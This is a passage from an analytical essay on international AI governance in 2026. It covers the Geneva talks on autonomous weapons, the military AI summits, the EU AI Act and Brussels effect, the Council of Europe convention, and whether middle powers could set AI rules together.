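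### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. It is a framework treaty to which members have added five protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so any one can block a new protocol.

In 2023 the countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked a group of experts, chaired by the Netherlands, to draft by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. They did not decide whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2025, 42 countries considered the group's draft a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In early September 2026 nearly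 130 countries agreed on a text that defined the weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)).

The members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference, held about every five years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments that were in favour of the idea or open to it (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

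Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, and the conference continued informally for the rest of the week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the main proposal shrank:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol, to finish by 2028.
- By Thursday evening, brackets marked all the important words as disputed, and "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
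- On Friday and in the night that followed, the majority gave up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts.
- At about two on Saturday morning, the text still said "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

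The final text gives the expert group two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The members will decide afterwards whether it is binding, and that decision will also need consensus.

Reports differ on which states were to blame for the weaker result. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes it mainly to Russia. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding rules, and Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) adds India. Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, says Russia made the last demands but the United States had also been weakening the text. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

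The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post thought that "the military powers managed to impose many obstacles" but that a protocol remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome.

The consensus rule gives Panama the same veto as Russia, so this result alone does not prove military power. Strength does affect which states can keep using that veto. American pressure ended small states' resistance in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but nobody at Geneva could put comparable pressure on Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions, or on the United States.

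The majority could leave the Geneva talks. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), the former nuclear-safeguards official Tariq Rauf says the states most committed to a treaty are increasingly willing to leave. The model would be the Oslo process, which produced a ban on cluster bombs in 2008 without the United States, Russia or China, much as Canada and others had banned landmines. The General Assembly could also call a conference that decides by vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

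A treaty written that way might leave out the armies that most want the weapons. Deen quotes an estimate by the US defence secretary that drones cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. Most of these drones still have human pilots, but each side jams the other's radio links, so both have a strong reason to let a drone finish its attack without a pilot. Chesterman observes that many governments that worry about autonomous weapons have nonetheless quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of them out of sympathy with its defence against Russia.

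### The summits on military AI

In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits do not need consensus, since each government decides whether to sign the final document.

About sixty countries, including the United States and China, signed a short call to action at The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed. The United States and China declined, and Russia did not sign either. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine signed.

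The 2026 document contains twenty non-binding principles. They include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing, and training for operators. Where national security allows, governments should also share information about how they supervise military AI.

Countries may have stopped signing partly because the texts became more specific. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because none wanted to limit itself more than its rivals did. By then, Washington had also turned against international AI rules in general, and relations between the United States and Europe were poor, which may have kept some American allies away.

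By signing, Britain and France showed that nuclear-armed permanent members of the Security Council will sometimes accept such principles. But neither has a frontier model. The two countries that could do most with military AI agreed to the vaguest version in 2023 and have since moved away from such principles.

### How a market can make rules

The EU can apply its AI Act to foreign companies without their governments' consent. The European Parliament and the member governments adopted the Act in 2024. It applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to some systems abroad whose results people use in the EU.

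The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the wider process the *Brussels effect*. A company that wants to sell in a large, rich market has to meet the rules there. If making separate versions for other markets costs more than following the strictest rules everywhere, the company will follow them everywhere, and people in other countries get the European standard without a treaty. Other governments may then copy the law, partly because their own exporters already comply with it.

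Bradford identifies several conditions for this. The market must be large, and its officials must have the expertise to regulate and the will to be strict. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as sales to consumers. It must also be hard to make separate versions of the product for different markets.

AI meets the last condition only in part. Training a second frontier model for Europe would be very expensive, so rules about training data or safety tests could affect the one model that everybody uses. But a company can change how a finished model behaves in one region, or keep it out of that region. Meta did the latter in 2024, when the licence for some Llama models that could interpret images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

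The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose a systemic risk, and their developers must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that explains how to comply. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

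This counts as rule-setting under the definition in the first section, because European legislators decided what some of the world's most capable companies must do and the American government had no vote.

### Delays, and what the Act leaves out

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone a large part of the Act. The rules for *high-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were due in August 2026. The technical standards that companies needed were late, and European firms complained about the cost. The American government had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules it considered unfair to American companies. During 2026 the European Parliament and the member governments backed a delay to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices.

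The delay weakens the case for a Brussels effect only partly, because the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, took effect on time. It casts doubt on whether the EU meets Bradford's condition that a regulator be willing to be strict, and companies may now wait for further changes before they adapt. Other governments also have less reason to copy the law soon. South Korea went ahead with its own AI law in January 2026, but with much smaller fines.

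It is hard to tell how far American pressure caused the delay, because European companies and several member governments also wanted it. If foreign threats did matter, they did so by making it riskier for Europeans to keep a rule that only they could change.

The Act's limits matter more for relations among great powers. It does not apply to AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also leaves out most of what a company does with a model inside its own laboratories in California, where the strongest models are used before release. A Chinese developer that gives its model away and earns nothing in Europe has little to fear from a fine. DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the threshold for systemic risk, though the Commission could still designate it separately.

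### A treaty with room to opt out

The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its members negotiated the treaty with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico. China did not take part, and the organisation had expelled Russia in 2022.

The convention requires members to ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, people affected by an AI system should be able to challenge decisions based on it. Each country works out the details itself, and no new court enforces the convention. Members meet to discuss how they are carrying it out.

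The United States influenced the text before deciding whether to join. It wanted the treaty to cover governments but not private companies, while the EU wanted both. Under the compromise, every member must apply the rules to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other companies, a member can either apply the same rules or address the risks by "other appropriate measures". The treaty does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

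The Biden administration signed the convention in September 2024, on the day it opened for signature. The United States has not ratified it, and the Trump administration's opposition to international AI rules makes ratification unlikely. Unlike the trade organisation planned at Havana, the AI convention can survive without the United States, because it takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe.

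The last row of the table separates the adoption of a rule from its effect on the two countries with the most AI capability.

| | UN panel and Dialogue | Geneva weapons talks | 2026 military AI summit | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | UN members, led by Costa Rica and Spain | 128 members, with a Dutch chair for the expert group | The host and its partners | EU institutions | 46 members, the EU and eleven other states |
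| Who can block | No single state | Any member | No single state | The European Parliament or enough member governments | Each main negotiator, in practice |
| Who is exempt | Military users of AI | Not yet decided | States that do not sign | Military and national security users | Defence; national security and many companies, in part |
| Who enforces | Nobody | Nobody yet | Each signatory | The European Commission and national authorities, with fines | Each member |
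| Who can afford to stay outside | Every state | Any state | Every state | Companies that can do without European customers | Every state |
| Effect on the United States and China | No duties | No new duties | None; neither signed | Binds companies that sell in Europe, not armed forces | None; the United States signed but has not ratified |

### Could middle powers set terms together?

At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for a coalition of middle powers. He argued that the great powers were using economic ties as weapons, and that middle powers should act together because a country that is not at the table is "on the menu". Alex Amadori and colleagues, who research AI risk, proposed a more specific plan in 2025, in which middle powers would agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, then use trade restrictions and export controls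 to press the United States and China to stop as well.

The foreign affairs columnist Gideon Rachman is sceptical. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen summit, he argues that smaller nations are "already dangerously dependent" and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* (Vashistha, 2026) likewise finds that the rest of the world has little say in how companies build and test AI or how governments regulate it.

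The coalition's combined resources look considerable. Countries other than the United States and China have nearly twice China's share of AI compute, the EU's market of about 450 million people, and several essential chip firms. But American companies own much of that compute, and the chip firms are subject to American pressure.

These countries have voted against American wishes despite their dependence. On the 2025 resolution about military AI, only four states sided with the United States, and nearly all its allies voted the other way. Voting for a recommendation carries little risk, but it is much harder for a government to block exports or fine a company when its army needs American weapons and its ministries run on American software. The International Criminal Court said in 2025 that it would replace its Microsoft office software after American sanctions raised fears that it could lose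 access.

The middle powers share a fear of exclusion, but they do not yet agree on the rules they would write. India opposed the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates abstained, while EU members such as Austria led the campaign for a treaty. Japan, South Korea, India and the Emirates have joined the United States' supply-chain partnership. Chesterman criticises writing on AI governance for discussing what "we" should do without asking who "we" are, and the same objection applies to treating the middle powers as one group.

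The prospects of larger groups of states depend on how much their rules require the great powers' cooperation. In Gruber's account, founders can go ahead if they gain even when others stay out. Governments that want tested and well-documented AI products can do this by setting conditions for sales in their own countries. If Japan, South Korea, Canada and Brazil adopted the EU's conditions, a company would lose far more by leaving all those markets than by leaving only the EU. Governments that want to stop the development of superintelligence, or to keep autonomous weapons off the battlefield, gain little unless the United States and China also stop. To make them stop, these governments would have to use their hold on chipmaking against both countries at once, and keep using it while both retaliated.
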